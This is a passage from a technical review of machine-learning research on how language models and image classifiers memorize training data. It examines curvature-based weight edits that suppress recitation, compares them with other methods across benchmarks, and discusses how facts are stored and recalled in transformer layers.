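$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j$$

They rank the pairs by $\lambda_i\mu_j$ and keep pairs, starting with the largest, until these hold a chosen fraction of the total mass, $(\sum_i \lambda_i)(\sum_j \mu_j)$. They then set every other $C_{ij}$ to zero and rebuild the matrix.

A 2×2 matrix is enough to show the rule at work. With $\lambda = (9, 1)$ and $\mu = (4, 1)$, the four masses are:

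| | $\mu_1 = 4$ | $\mu_2 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda_1 = 9$ | 36 | 9 |
| $\lambda_2 = 1$ | 4 | 1 |

The total is 50. A 60% threshold requires a mass of 30, which the first pair already exceeds, so only one pair survives. A 90% threshold requires 45, and the first two pairs supply exactly that. If the eigenvectors happen to be the coordinate axes, the edit does this to an example matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 \\ 5 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{60\%}\; \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 \\ 5 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{90\%}\; \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

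The 5 is the largest entry, but the rule removes it both times because the rule ignores how much of $W$ lies in a channel. Deleting a channel raises the loss by roughly $\frac{1}{2}\lambda_i\mu_j C_{ij}^2$, which is 50 for the 5 and 40.5 for the 3, so shrinking the matrix with the least damage would mean deleting the 3 first. Merullo and colleagues are instead looking for channels that few texts use, regardless of how much of $W$ lies in them.

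Merullo and colleagues estimated $G$ and $A$ from about 20 million tokens, a sample that probably misses most rare memorized passages. A channel used only for those passages would therefore have a low mass and look almost perfectly flat, which suits their purpose.

The other feature, which is less helpful, is that the Fisher matrix gives little weight to any token the model predicts confidently. With two possible tokens, the curvature with respect to the difference in their scores is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of one of them. This is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. A recited passage could therefore contribute little to the curvature because the model predicts it confidently, even if the model uses the same weights for many texts.

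### Whether memorized text uses the flat directions

Before changing any weights, Merullo and colleagues checked whether memorized and ordinary text produce activations in different directions. They ran both kinds of text through OLMo-2 7B and compared how strongly the activations aligned with the eigenvectors in each band of the curvature ranking.

At the input to the MLP in layer 22 of 32, memorized text activated the bottom half of the eigenvectors 23.1% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the top tenth 26% more strongly. In the bands between, the difference shifted progressively from one to the other. This supports a graded spectrum, but both kinds of text activate all of it, and their activations differ by about a quarter at either end. An edit at any threshold will therefore also remove something that ordinary text uses.

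The separation was larger in an image classifier that Merullo and colleagues trained, where ordinary images activated the top tenth in the last layer more than twice as strongly as memorized ones. Versions trained with more weight decay generally showed a sharper separation.

### Editing OLMo-2

For the main experiment, Merullo and colleagues edited two of the three weight matrices in each MLP from layers 23 to 25, counting from zero. These two, the up and gate projections, expand the layer's input into a longer vector, and the third compresses it again. They kept 60% of the curvature mass.

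The study measured recitation on two sets of text. One contains passages from the training data that the model completes exactly for 48 tokens after a 64-token prompt. The other contains 512 historical quotations whose last eight tokens the model supplies correctly. The study tuned the methods on half of the training passages and tested them on the other half and on all the quotations.

The comparison method, BalancedSubnet, is supervised. It learns which individual MLP weights to switch off so that the loss rises on a forget set of memorized passages and stays low on a retain set of ordinary text. Merullo and colleagues also tried a simpler edit based on the singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into components and ranks them by how much each contributes to the matrix. This edit uses no text to choose the components.

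| Model and edit | Training passages recited exactly | Quotations completed exactly | Perplexity on general text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| 7B, BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| 7B, SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| 7B, curvature | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| 1B, original | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.19 |
| 1B, BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.41 |
| 1B, SVD | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.94 |
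| 1B, curvature | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.53 |

The quotations are the more informative test because none of the methods had used them. In the larger model, BalancedSubnet left 60% of them intact, while the curvature edit left only 16.1%. Learning to block particular passages need not affect others, but the curvature edit removes something that many memorized texts rely on.

However, the curvature edit makes the model noticeably worse at predicting general text. Perplexity rose from 19.04 to 22.84, which is an increase in average loss of about 0.18 per token. BalancedSubnet raised perplexity slightly more in the 7B model but less in the 1B model, so the perplexity advantage that Merullo and colleagues report does not hold at both sizes. BalancedSubnet also changed the model's ranking of likely next tokens less than the curvature edit did. The curvature edit harms some skills much more than others,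 which an average over general text cannot show.

The edited model usually replaces the memorized text with something plausible. Given the opening of the first Harry Potter book, it still places the Dursleys in Privet Drive but adds "London" and then continues almost as in the original. BalancedSubnet, by contrast, often makes the model repeat a single word, such as "measure", in response to a memorized prompt. A completion with one changed word doesn't count as an exact recitation, so Merullo and colleagues also counted completions that were at least 75% correct. After the curvature edit, the model reached this threshold on 8.8% of the training passages and 23.8% of the quotations.

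The edited 7B model still correctly continues the preamble to the United States Constitution and the parable of the pearl of great price, as we would expect if heavy repetition raises average curvature. But it no longer does so for the witches' chant from *Macbeth*, which must also be common in web text, so these few examples don't establish a rule. Merullo and colleagues removed near-identical passages from their set but did not sort the remaining passages by number of copies, so their results don't show whether the edit suppresses recollected text as readily as recited text.

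The suppressed text may still be in the model, since a different prompt evidently recovers some of it. Changing the position of the prompts roughly doubled the average run of correct tokens, from 6.6 to 13.3 after the curvature edit and from 4.6 to 9.8 after BalancedSubnet. Older methods did worse, with runs of 35 or 36 tokens after the same change.

### Editing an image classifier

It is hard to say exactly what a language model should produce after forgetting a passage. An image classifier trained on random labels avoids this problem. Merullo and colleagues assigned random labels to 10% of the training images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, then trained a vision transformer with 86 million weights on the collection. No general rule predicts a random label, so the model can learn these labels only by memorizing them. If an edit removes only the memorized label, the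 model should classify the picture by what it shows.

That is largely what happened when they edited the first and last MLPs and kept 75% of the curvature mass. After the edit, the model gave the false label to 3.5% of the mislabelled images, down from 81.6%, and the true label to 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, though a model trained only on correct labels reached 77.2%. The SVD edit removed just as many false labels, but it recovered the true label for fewer of the mislabelled images (58.9%) and raised accuracy on new images by less than a percentage point.

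The classifier improved on new images, whereas OLMo-2's perplexity got worse. False labels are useless by design, so a classifier loses nothing when it forgets them. A language model's rarely used weights, however, also hold information that helps it predict text.

### How much of the effect depends on curvature

The SVD results complicate the explanation because, in the 7B model, the SVD edit matched the curvature edit on exact recitation and had slightly lower perplexity. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the singular vectors of a trained matrix may happen to line up with its directions of high and low curvature, but they did not test this directly. Alternatively, almost any edit that discards minor components of the right layers may impair recitation.

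Exact recitation is easy to disrupt. A model that got each token right 93% of the time, independently of the others, would recite a 48-token passage correctly only about 3% of the time. General damage to the model could in principle explain much of the fall on the training passages. It explains the loss of quotations less well, because BalancedSubnet raised perplexity by a similar amount but left most of the quotations intact. A more direct control would remove random components from the same layers until perplexity rose by the same amount, and count the recitations that remained.

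Other results favour curvature more clearly. It beat SVD on quotations in the 1B model (27.7% against 39.6%, where lower is better) and recovered more true labels in the classifier. It also ordered the bands of activation correctly. The SVD ranking did not, since the top tenth of the singular vectors in OLMo-2's last layer responded 26% more strongly to memorized text.

The method also needs some supervision. Goodfire describes it as free of optimization, but acknowledges using a small set of known memorized text to decide which layers to edit and how strongly. Its researchers tried groups of up to three of the 32 layers and thresholds from 60% to 90%, and kept the best combination. The quotations were not used to make that choice, so the result on them is still a fair test. But someone without examples of memorized text would not have known to edit layers 23 to 25, because curvature alone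 does not identify them.

### The separation with exact Fisher matrices

K-FAC is an approximation, and Merullo and colleagues warn that it may be unreliable for the smallest eigenvalues. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, avoided this problem by using networks small enough for them to compute the exact Fisher matrix of each layer. Most of their experiments used ResNet-20, a small image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes.

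They added 500 images of random noise to the training set, each with a random label, and trained the network until it classified everything correctly. They then projected the weights of one layer at a time onto its top Fisher eigenvectors. In the first layer, about 45 eigenvectors were enough for nearly full accuracy on real photographs, while accuracy on the noise images stayed below 30%. The separation in this layer is therefore real and does not depend on K-FAC. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as they kept more eigenvectors, so there was no separation. Nearly all the useful information in that layer lies in the top 5% of directions.

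Bernstein and colleagues also measured how widely the network uses each direction, which an eigenvalue alone cannot show. If example $i$ contributes $c_i$ to the curvature of a direction, the participation ratio over $n$ examples is:

$$\Psi = \frac{\left(\sum_i c_i\right)^2}{n \sum_i c_i^2}$$

It is 1 if all examples contribute equally and $1/n$ if only one contributes. In the earlier example with 1,000 training texts, it would be 1 for the direction that all texts use and 0.001 for the direction that only one uses. The direction that ten texts use, each with curvature 100, would score 0.01, although its average curvature is the same as that of the direction all texts use.

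In the first layer of the network trained on noise images, the ratio fell about tenfold from the top of the Fisher ranking to the bottom. Real photographs dominated the top directions, and noise images contributed mainly to the bottom ones. This is direct evidence that low curvature can indicate narrow use.

When Bernstein and colleagues instead gave false labels to 10% of the real photographs, correctly and falsely labelled images contributed in the same proportion all along the ranking. Projecting the first layer still separated the two groups to some extent, and the network recovered some true labels. Narrow use cannot explain these results in the same way, because a photograph of a dog labelled "truck" presumably activates the same features as any other photograph of a dog.

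The result for these false labels also depended on which images they used to compute the Fisher matrix. In the network's third-to-last layer, the separation was clear when they used only correctly labelled images and much weaker when they included the falsely labelled ones. Across all layers at once, including the falsely labelled images made the separation disappear. Merullo and colleagues computed their statistics for OLMo-2 from a random sample of training text, without filtering out memorized passages. Such passages probably make up far less than a tenth of that sample, so they should weaken the separation less than the false labels did, but heavily duplicated text could still be common enough to matter.

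In another experiment, Bernstein and colleagues tested whether each memorized example has its own directions. They computed a Fisher matrix from a single image and removed its top directions from the network. Removing nine directions from one noise image's matrix left accuracy on the training photographs at 100% but reduced accuracy on the whole set of noise images to 75.6%. Memorized noise images therefore share directions. If memorized texts do too, this would help explain why the edit to OLMo-2 also suppressed quotations it was not tuned on.

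Bernstein and colleagues found similar results in a small transformer trained on something more abstract than images. Each training sequence consisted of number pairs generated by a hidden rule from a fixed set, so the model had to infer the rule from the earlier pairs. It first learned to handle new rules, but with more training it became worse at them as it memorized the fixed set. Projecting the MLP in the second of its three blocks onto top Fisher directions undid about half of that decline but reduced performance on the memorized rules. Doing the same to any other layer, including every attention layer, only made the model worse.

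### Why rare but useful information is lost too

Bernstein and colleagues explain the trade-off with a linear model that they can solve exactly. Each example has $r$ informative features and $d$ random ones, which serve as a barcode that identifies the example but says nothing about its correct label. Some training labels are wrong. A least-squares fit to $n$ examples uses the barcode to reproduce those errors, and this harms predictions for new examples. Deleting the barcode weights after training reduces the expected squared error by:

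$$\Delta R = \sigma^2\, \frac{d}{n - r - d - 1}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the total variance of the label noise. With 10 informative features, 100 barcode features and 1,000 examples, the saving is about 0.11 times the noise variance. With 200 examples it is 1.12 times, because the model has fewer examples per feature and fits more of the noise.

This formula assumes that we know which features form the barcode, but an edit based on eigenvectors has to find them from the data. The barcode features have a variance of 1, and an informative feature stands out from them only if its variance exceeds $1 + \sqrt{d/(n-r)}$. The threshold is about 1.32 with 1,000 examples and 1.73 with 200. Below it, the eigenvectors mix the informative feature with the barcode, so an edit that removes one also removes part of the other. When few labels are wrong, the best choice in this model is to remove nothing.

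Merullo and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Their edit improved a classifier trained on data with a tenth of the labels false, but made OLMo-2 worse at predicting general text, most of which contains no deliberate errors. The edit may not distinguish weak or rarely needed information from memorized strings. However, Bernstein and colleagues warn that individual layers may behave differently in much larger networks.

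### Which layers hold memorized text

Researchers who have looked for memorized content in different models have pointed to almost every depth:

| Study | Model | Evidence | Layers implicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merullo and colleagues | OLMo-2 7B | Editing MLPs | 23–25 of 32 |
| Merullo and colleagues | Vision transformer | Editing MLPs | First and last |
| Bernstein and colleagues | ResNet-20, noise images | Exact Fisher projection | First separates, last does not |
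| Eichin and colleagues | Pythia 1B | Loss gradients, deleting weights | Lowest |
| Dentan and colleagues | Larger Pythia models | Classifying attention patterns | Highest, for recalled text |

Model family accounts for some of the disagreement. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, studied 20 models from six families with the same methods. They disabled one attention head at a time, by replacing its output with the average of the other heads in its layer, and measured the head's importance by how far the model departed from the memorized text. The distribution of importance across layers was similar for models within a family and less similar between families. In both Pythia 12B and OLMo-2 13B, the heads that mattered for many kinds of text were mostly in the early-middle layers. In later layers, these heads became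 steadily rarer in Pythia, but OLMo-2 still had a number of them. The results of Eichin and colleagues, who studied Pythia, and Merullo and colleagues, who studied OLMo-2, differ in the same direction.

Chen and colleagues also traced how a memorized token emerges by applying the model's final output step to the activations in every layer, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. The probability of the right token rose slowly through the early layers and then very quickly in the later ones. When they added random noise in the first layer, later layers corrected some of the disturbance, but less of it when the text was memorized. Chen and colleagues suggest that early layers prepare the information needed for exact recitation and later layers turn it into a prediction. The late jump in probability is weak evidence for this, since it also occurs with text the model has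 not memorized.

The studies are also hard to compare because they covered different types of component. Merullo and colleagues edited only MLPs, while Chen and colleagues disabled only attention heads, so neither could have found what the other did. Eichin and colleagues examined both and got conflicting results. Alignment between memorized passages and their own updates was strongest in the MLPs, but most of the weights they deleted to stop recitation were in attention layers. They had left out the embeddings, which also scored highly, because deleting those damaged ordinary text as much as memorized text.

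These studies also address different questions. A model recites a passage through a long chain of steps, and recitation can fail if any one of them breaks. Successful deletion in a layer shows that recitation needs something there, but the text itself could be spread over many layers. Merullo and colleagues looked for the layers where an edit would suppress the most recitation with the least general damage. They arrived at layers 23 to 25, a result that may depend as much on how well memorized and ordinary text separate at that depth as on where OLMo-2 stores the passages.

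## Which tasks suffer when narrowly used weights are removed

The edit to layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B suppresses recitation but also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text, so it must remove other things too. Merullo and colleagues tested the edited model on trivia, logic and mathematics to find out what else the edit removes. The results are their main evidence for a spectrum from recitation to reasoning.

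### Scores before and after the edit

Merullo and colleagues sorted most of their tests into four groups. In the logical reasoning tests, the prompt contains all the information the model needs. In one of these, the model evaluates true-or-false expressions, and another uses an invented language, similar to pig Latin, with its rules given in the prompt. Open-book questions come with a source text. For closed-book questions, such as trivia or the capital of a country, the model must recall the answer from its weights. The mathematics tests include school word problems and two-digit sums.

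The edited model kept 95–106% of its original accuracy on logical reasoning, 93–99% on open-book questions, 74–86% on closed-book questions and 66–74% on mathematics. It could still complete only 3–16% of the memorized sequences. The paper's appendix gives raw scores for many of the tests. It also gives scores for BalancedSubnet, the supervised comparison method:

| Test | Original | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet | Share kept after curvature edit |
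|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions (logic) | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% | 106% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (27 mostly reasoning tasks) | 49.9% | 47.5% | 46.3% | 95% |
| OpenBookQA with the relevant fact | 88.8% | 89.4% | 88.4% | 101% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a passage) | 86.3% | 85.4% | 85.3% | 99% |
| TriviaQA with the source page | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% | 95% |
| TriviaQA from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% | 83% |
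| PopQA (facts from memory) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 77.9% | 74% |
| MMLU-Pro mathematics | 23.4% | 15.8% | 22.6% | 68% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% | 66% |

The three open-book scores work out at 95–101%, slightly above the published range.

The scores seem to fall into three clusters, although Merullo and colleagues describe a mostly smooth decline from logic to memorized text. Scores on logic and open-book questions drop little, those on closed-book recall and mathematics drop by between a seventh and a third, and recitation almost disappears. The worst closed-book result is level with the best mathematics result.

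Recitation may score so much lower partly because the model has to get more tokens right. At 93% accuracy per token, a model would recite only about 3% of 48-token passages but keep about 80% of its three-token answers, which is close to the TriviaQA result. Length does not explain the whole gap, though. The edited model completed 16% of the historical quotations, which require only eight tokens. That implies about 80% accuracy per token, and at that rate the model would keep only about half of its three-token answers.

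The scores within BIG-Bench Hard give better support for a selective effect. Accuracy fell from 62.4% to 39.6% on counting objects and from 29.2% to 11.6% on multi-step arithmetic. These two tasks account for about 60% of the net loss across the collection, and the other 25 tasks lost an average of one percentage point. The improvement on Boolean expressions is weak evidence that the edit improves logic, because it is about 12 questions in 250 and is the largest gain among 27 tasks.

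### The same kind of question with and without the source

Trivia and logic tasks differ in subject, answer length and way of answering. TriviaQA allows a much closer comparison. In both its closed-book and open-book versions, the model reads a trivia question and writes a short answer, but the open-book version also supplies the relevant Wikipedia page.

The original model scored 78.0% from memory and 76.0% with the page. The edit lowered the score from memory by 13.2 percentage points, but the score with the page by only 4.0. If the edited model had stopped understanding the questions or had trouble writing names, it should have failed on both versions, so the edit mainly damaged its ability to get the answer from its weights.

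BalancedSubnet had the opposite effect, although it raised perplexity slightly more than the curvature edit did. The model's score fell by 1.4 points when it answered from memory and by 5.2 points when it was given the page. On PopQA, its score fell by 2.8 points, compared with 20.9 after the curvature edit. Damaging the model by this amount therefore does not automatically cause the loss of recall seen with the curvature edit.

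A third recall test, Relations, does not follow the pattern of the other two. The curvature edit lowered accuracy from 74.9% to 64.4%, while the appendix lists BalancedSubnet's score as 0.268. Unless that figure is a misprint, BalancedSubnet did far more damage, whether the score means 26.8% or 0.268%.

The edited model also did much better when it could choose from a list of answers. On OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, accuracy barely changed when the accompanying fact was left out, going from 80.4% to 80.0%. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, accuracy fell by 1.6 points in history and rose by 1.0 in psychology. These questions may depend on more widely used knowledge than trivia does, or the edit may weaken a fact enough that the model cannot write it unaided but can still recognize it among the options. In either case, the 74–86% range does not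 apply to factual knowledge in general.

### Which directions each task activates

Merullo and colleagues' second line of evidence does not depend on the edit. They measured how strongly the activations for each task align with different parts of the curvature ranking, then compared the result with memorized and ordinary text. For one direction or band of directions $C$, the activation ratio is:

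$$R_C = \frac{\lVert C x_{\text{mem}} \rVert}{\lVert C x_{\text{task}} \rVert}$$

Here $x_{\text{mem}}$ is an activation from memorized text and $x_{\text{task}}$ is one from the task. If the ratio is above 1 in the bottom half of the ranking, memorized text activates the low-curvature directions more strongly than the task does. A second version of the ratio uses ordinary text instead of memorized text.

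Two-digit sums and TriviaQA lost accuracy after the edit, but Boolean expressions and OpenBookQA questions given with the relevant fact did not. In the edited layers, the two tasks that lost accuracy resembled memorized text, activating the bottom of the ranking more strongly, relative to the top, than ordinary text did. Memorized text activated the bottom half about 1.6 times as strongly as the OpenBookQA questions did, and also more strongly than Boolean expressions did.

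Merullo and colleagues consider this a very close match, but they show only four tasks, two from each end of the range, and report no correlation across all their benchmarks. These four tasks cannot show whether the ratios predict smaller differences, such as the larger loss on PopQA than on TriviaQA. The ratio also measures only the strength of the signal entering a direction, and a strong signal may not affect the answer.

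The prompt format may explain some of the result. Each arithmetic prompt contained five solved sums and no other context, which is unusual in ordinary text, so its activations might fall in low-curvature directions whether or not the model had memorized any sums. Curvature also depends on the data used to estimate it, as Bernstein and colleagues found in image classifiers. Estimating it from text with many more sums would presumably raise the curvature of the directions that arithmetic uses, and the edit might then not remove them. Merullo and colleagues do not report such a test.

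### Low scores can hide losses

Inferring a difference in mechanism from this order assumes that the tests can detect a loss in each ability. Some of the logic tests can't, because the original model scored so low that the edit could hardly have lowered its scores. In three BIG-Bench Hard tasks, the model must track three, five or seven objects as people swap them. The original model scored 34.8%, 20.4% and 15.2%, while guessing would give about 33%, 20% and 14%. It scored zero on another task, completing sequences of brackets.

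The usual remedy is to measure how much of the accuracy above chance the model keeps:

$$c = \frac{a_{\text{after}} - \kappa}{a_{\text{before}} - \kappa}$$

where $a$ is accuracy and $\kappa$ is the accuracy from guessing. On a test of formal fallacies, the score fell from 54% to 52%. The model kept 96% of its raw accuracy, but only half of its accuracy above the 50% that guessing would give. The change is only about five questions, so this test tells us almost nothing.

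Other tests show more clearly that the model could still do logic after the edit. Three tasks ask it to work out the order of three, five or seven objects from clues. Its average score was 43.2% before the edit and 43.9% afterwards, and guessing would give about 23%. Correcting for guessing also makes the loss in mathematics larger, so the broad contrast between logic and mathematics remains. If guessing gives 10% on MMLU-Pro mathematics, the edited model kept 44% of its accuracy above chance. Without the correction, the figure is 68%.

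*What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) removed layers from small models in four families. Knowledge appeared robust until the scores were corrected for guessing, after which one family showed no measurable knowledge. Function calling and mathematics were among the most damaged abilities in every family, but the order of the other abilities varied.

### Some answers are easier to disrupt

Some tasks may suffer more than others because their answers are easy to disrupt, whichever weights are damaged. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, Wang and Bagci (2026) tested this explanation on eight models with up to 32 billion weights. They applied four kinds of random damage, such as adding noise to the weights or deleting layers. They also used three compression methods, which reduce the computing resources a model needs by deleting weights or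 storing them less precisely.

They described the accuracy above chance that remains on task $m$ after damage $d$ as:

$$c_m(d) \approx e^{-n_m h(d)}$$

The strength of the damage, $h(d)$, is the same for every task, and $n_m$ measures how fragile the task is. If damage leaves 50% of the accuracy on a task with $n_m = 1$, it leaves 25% on a task with $n_m = 2$. Tasks should therefore fail in the same order whatever the type of damage.

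For short answers, tasks failed in largely the same order under two types of random damage, with a median correlation of 0.90 within a model. Tasks tended to fail later if the undamaged model gave the right answer a much higher probability than the most likely wrong one. This margin explained a median of 63% of the variation in how early tasks failed. Writing an answer was 1.5 times as fragile as choosing one from a list, and sums became more fragile with each extra number. These findings could explain much of what Merullo and colleagues observed, even if neither arithmetic nor recall depends on special weights.

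However, the curvature edit and BalancedSubnet damaged different tasks, so fragility cannot be the whole explanation. BalancedSubnet lowered accuracy on word sorting from 13.6% to 0.4% and on adjective order by 18.4 points, but on multi-step arithmetic by only 2.0 points. The curvature edit left word sorting unchanged and lowered accuracy by 4.4 points on adjective order and 17.6 points on arithmetic. Word sorting also requires an exact written answer, so the need for exact answers cannot by itself explain the losses.

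Wang and Bagci damaged weights throughout each model, so their ordering of tasks may not apply to edits that target a few layers. The ordering was also less consistent for tasks with long answers, where only 10 of 16 combinations of task and model kept roughly the same position under two kinds of damage. These tasks included GSM8K, one of the main mathematics tests that Merullo and colleagues used.

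### Other ways of damaging a model

The gap between closed-book and open-book performance also appears when models are made smaller without selecting weights by curvature. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) reduced model size either by deleting weights or by training smaller models from the start. Reductions of more than 30% clearly impaired recall of facts from training, while reductions of 60–70% largely preserved the ability to use information in the prompt. This supports the claim that recall depends more on stored detail. But a smaller model has less room for everything, so the result does not show that facts and reasoning use different weights.

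Arithmetic also suffers under less selective pruning. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found large losses on 200 simple arithmetic problems after removing whole layers, even when the test considered only the first token of the answer. A loss of arithmetic is therefore poor evidence by itself that the model had memorized the answers.

Other studies found that deleting weights hurt reasoning more than knowledge. In *UniComp* (2026), a Llama model with eight billion weights kept 84% of its original score on knowledge tests after some weights were deleted, but only 40% on reasoning tests. The knowledge tests were multiple-choice, so the difference may be partly due to the test format.

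Which tasks suffer most can also change as more of the model is removed. *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts* (2026) studied models whose layers contain many small networks, called experts, only a few of which process each token. When one model used six experts per token instead of eight, it kept 97.5% of its score on knowledge questions and slightly more on mathematics and code. With only two experts, it kept 60.4% on knowledge questions but 13.5% on mathematics and code, possibly because a long solution has many steps and an error in any of them can spoil the answer.

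Merullo and colleagues report task scores at only one edit strength, and a stronger edit might damage multi-step logic more than recall. At that strength, the most distinctive result is the large loss in arithmetic, since mild expert pruning and BalancedSubnet both affected mathematics much less.

### What the edit leaves untested

Even if the curvature edit specifically affects recall and arithmetic, the tasks that survive it may not depend on high-curvature directions. Logical reasoning might rely on the attention layers or the other 29 MLP layers, which the edit did not change. The three edited layers were also chosen because editing them strongly suppressed recitation with little general damage, a criterion that favours layers that other abilities depend on less.

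BalancedSubnet is a useful control because it damages general prediction by a similar amount. But its training protects ordinary text, so it does not show what an arbitrary edit would do. Deleting random components would be a better control, and would also help to interpret the recitation results. Deleting high-curvature components would test whether logic depends on them. The appendix reports neither, and it gives no task scores for the edit based on singular values, which suppressed recitation about as well in this model. It also omits error estimates and task results for other layers. For the one-billion-weight model it reports only the effect on memorized text, so the order of tasks comes from a single model.

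Low average curvature also does not distinguish a memorized item from a specialized procedure. If few texts require addition, the directions that implement an exact addition procedure could have low curvature too, as Merullo and colleagues acknowledge. Goodfire describes the edit as potentially heavy-handed and leaves open how it would affect advanced mathematics in more capable models, where reasoning matters more than arithmetic.

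### Knowledge and reasoning in unmodified models

Another approach is to compare what happens inside a model with no weights removed when it works on different tasks. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang and colleagues labelled each of their 24 benchmarks knowledge-centred or reasoning-centred, depending on whether it mainly tests recall or reasoning, though many need both.

They first measured how widely a model spreads its attention over the prompt, using the entropy:

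$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the share of attention on position $j$. Entropy is zero if all the attention goes to one position and about 4.6 if it is spread evenly over 100. They also measured sparsity, the share of values in each layer's output that are close to zero.

Sparsity in the lowest layers varied between benchmarks but did not differ significantly between the two groups. Adding "Answer:" to the end of every prompt changed the ranking of benchmarks considerably. Wang and colleagues therefore drew no conclusions about knowledge and reasoning from this measurement.

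A classifier trained to identify the right answer before the model replied showed a clearer difference. Across three models, it did better on two knowledge-centred benchmarks than on two reasoning-centred ones, though for one model the size of the gap depended heavily on which benchmarks were compared. The average gap remained when both groups of benchmarks used the same prompt template. We would expect this if a model can often retrieve a fact before it starts writing but has to work out other answers step by step. The same weights could still do both, with reasoning using them more times.

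The models' representations of right and wrong answers also differed more on the knowledge-centred benchmarks. But the wrong options in a mathematics test are often near misses with similar wording, so this may reflect how the questions were written. In Qwen2.5-7B, the one model whose attention was tracked while it wrote out its answers, attention entropy varied more during incorrect responses than correct ones. This happened on science, mathematics and logic questions alike, so it may be a sign of error, but it does not distinguish the two kinds of task.

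Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved average reasoning scores in 14 of 16 models. Knowledge scores rose in nine, with no significant change overall. This is further evidence that the two kinds of task require different processing, but it does not show which weights each kind uses. A causal claim would have required an intervention, such as disabling a layer or copying activations from one run into another. The benchmarks also differ in subject, wording and how the answer options were written.

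A model may not solve a benchmark in the way its label suggests. Wang and colleagues replaced the correct option in science and mathematics questions with "none of the above", which then became the right answer. Median accuracy fell by about 35 percentage points, but by only about one point when "none of the above" was added as an extra wrong option. Models that had worked out the answer without relying on the options should have lost less accuracy when it was missing from the list.

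## How facts are stored and recalled

The curvature edit made OLMo-2 much worse at answering trivia questions from memory, but had less effect when the prompt included the source page. To work out what the edit damaged, we need to know how a model stores facts in its weights and how it retrieves them.

As the earlier example of Obama's birthplace showed, a model needs more than a stored sentence to learn a fact. It must connect the birthplace with Obama himself, so that it can give the answer in wordings that did not appear in its training data.

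### From "France" to "Paris"

Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and each word is one token. The model keeps a vector for each position in the prompt, and every block adds to it:

$$x^{(l)} = x^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}$$

Here $a^{(l)}$ comes from the attention layer and $m^{(l)}$ from the MLP layer. The model predicts the next token from the final vector at "is". That position starts with no information about France, and only attention can move that information there.

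*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) introduced an influential way of reading the MLP's contribution:

$$m = \sum_i \phi(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

Each term belongs to one neuron. Its key $k_i$ is a pattern the neuron detects in the input, and its value $v_i$ is the vector the neuron adds when it finds a match. The function $\phi$ suppresses poor matches. If the vector for "France" matches one key with a score of 3 and another with a score of −1, and $\phi$ turns negative scores into zero, the layer adds three times the first value and none of the second. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) illustrates this with the name Jordan. The MLP first combines features of the name to identify the basketball player, then adds facts about him, such as his sport and team. The paper notes that this is idealized, because real models spread each feature over many neurons.

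In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing to find which layers matter for recalling a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-weight model, on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved its activations. In a second run, they added random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", which made the right answer, "Seattle", less likely. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored the saved activation at one position and layer. If this makes "Seattle" likely again, that activation carries information the model uses to produce the answer.

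Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

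To test this, they changed single facts by editing one MLP matrix, a method they called ROME. Let $k$ be the input that the Space Needle produces at the matrix $W$, and let $v$ be an output that would make the model answer "Paris". The edited matrix is:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1}k}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$. The matrix $C$ records how strongly ordinary text activates each input direction. Its inverse shifts the change towards directions that ordinary text rarely uses, which protects other facts. In a test of 10,000 edits, the model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. The curvature edit also targets rarely used directions, but Merullo and colleagues applied it to the other two matrices in each MLP.

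In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how information moves from the subject to the answer. They studied the same size of GPT-2 and the six-billion-weight GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts that each model completed correctly. They blocked the last position from attending to either the subject or the rest of the prompt, a few layers at a time. Blocking the rest of the prompt, which expresses the relation, lowered the probability of the answer by 35–45%. Blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%, and this effect came in later layers.

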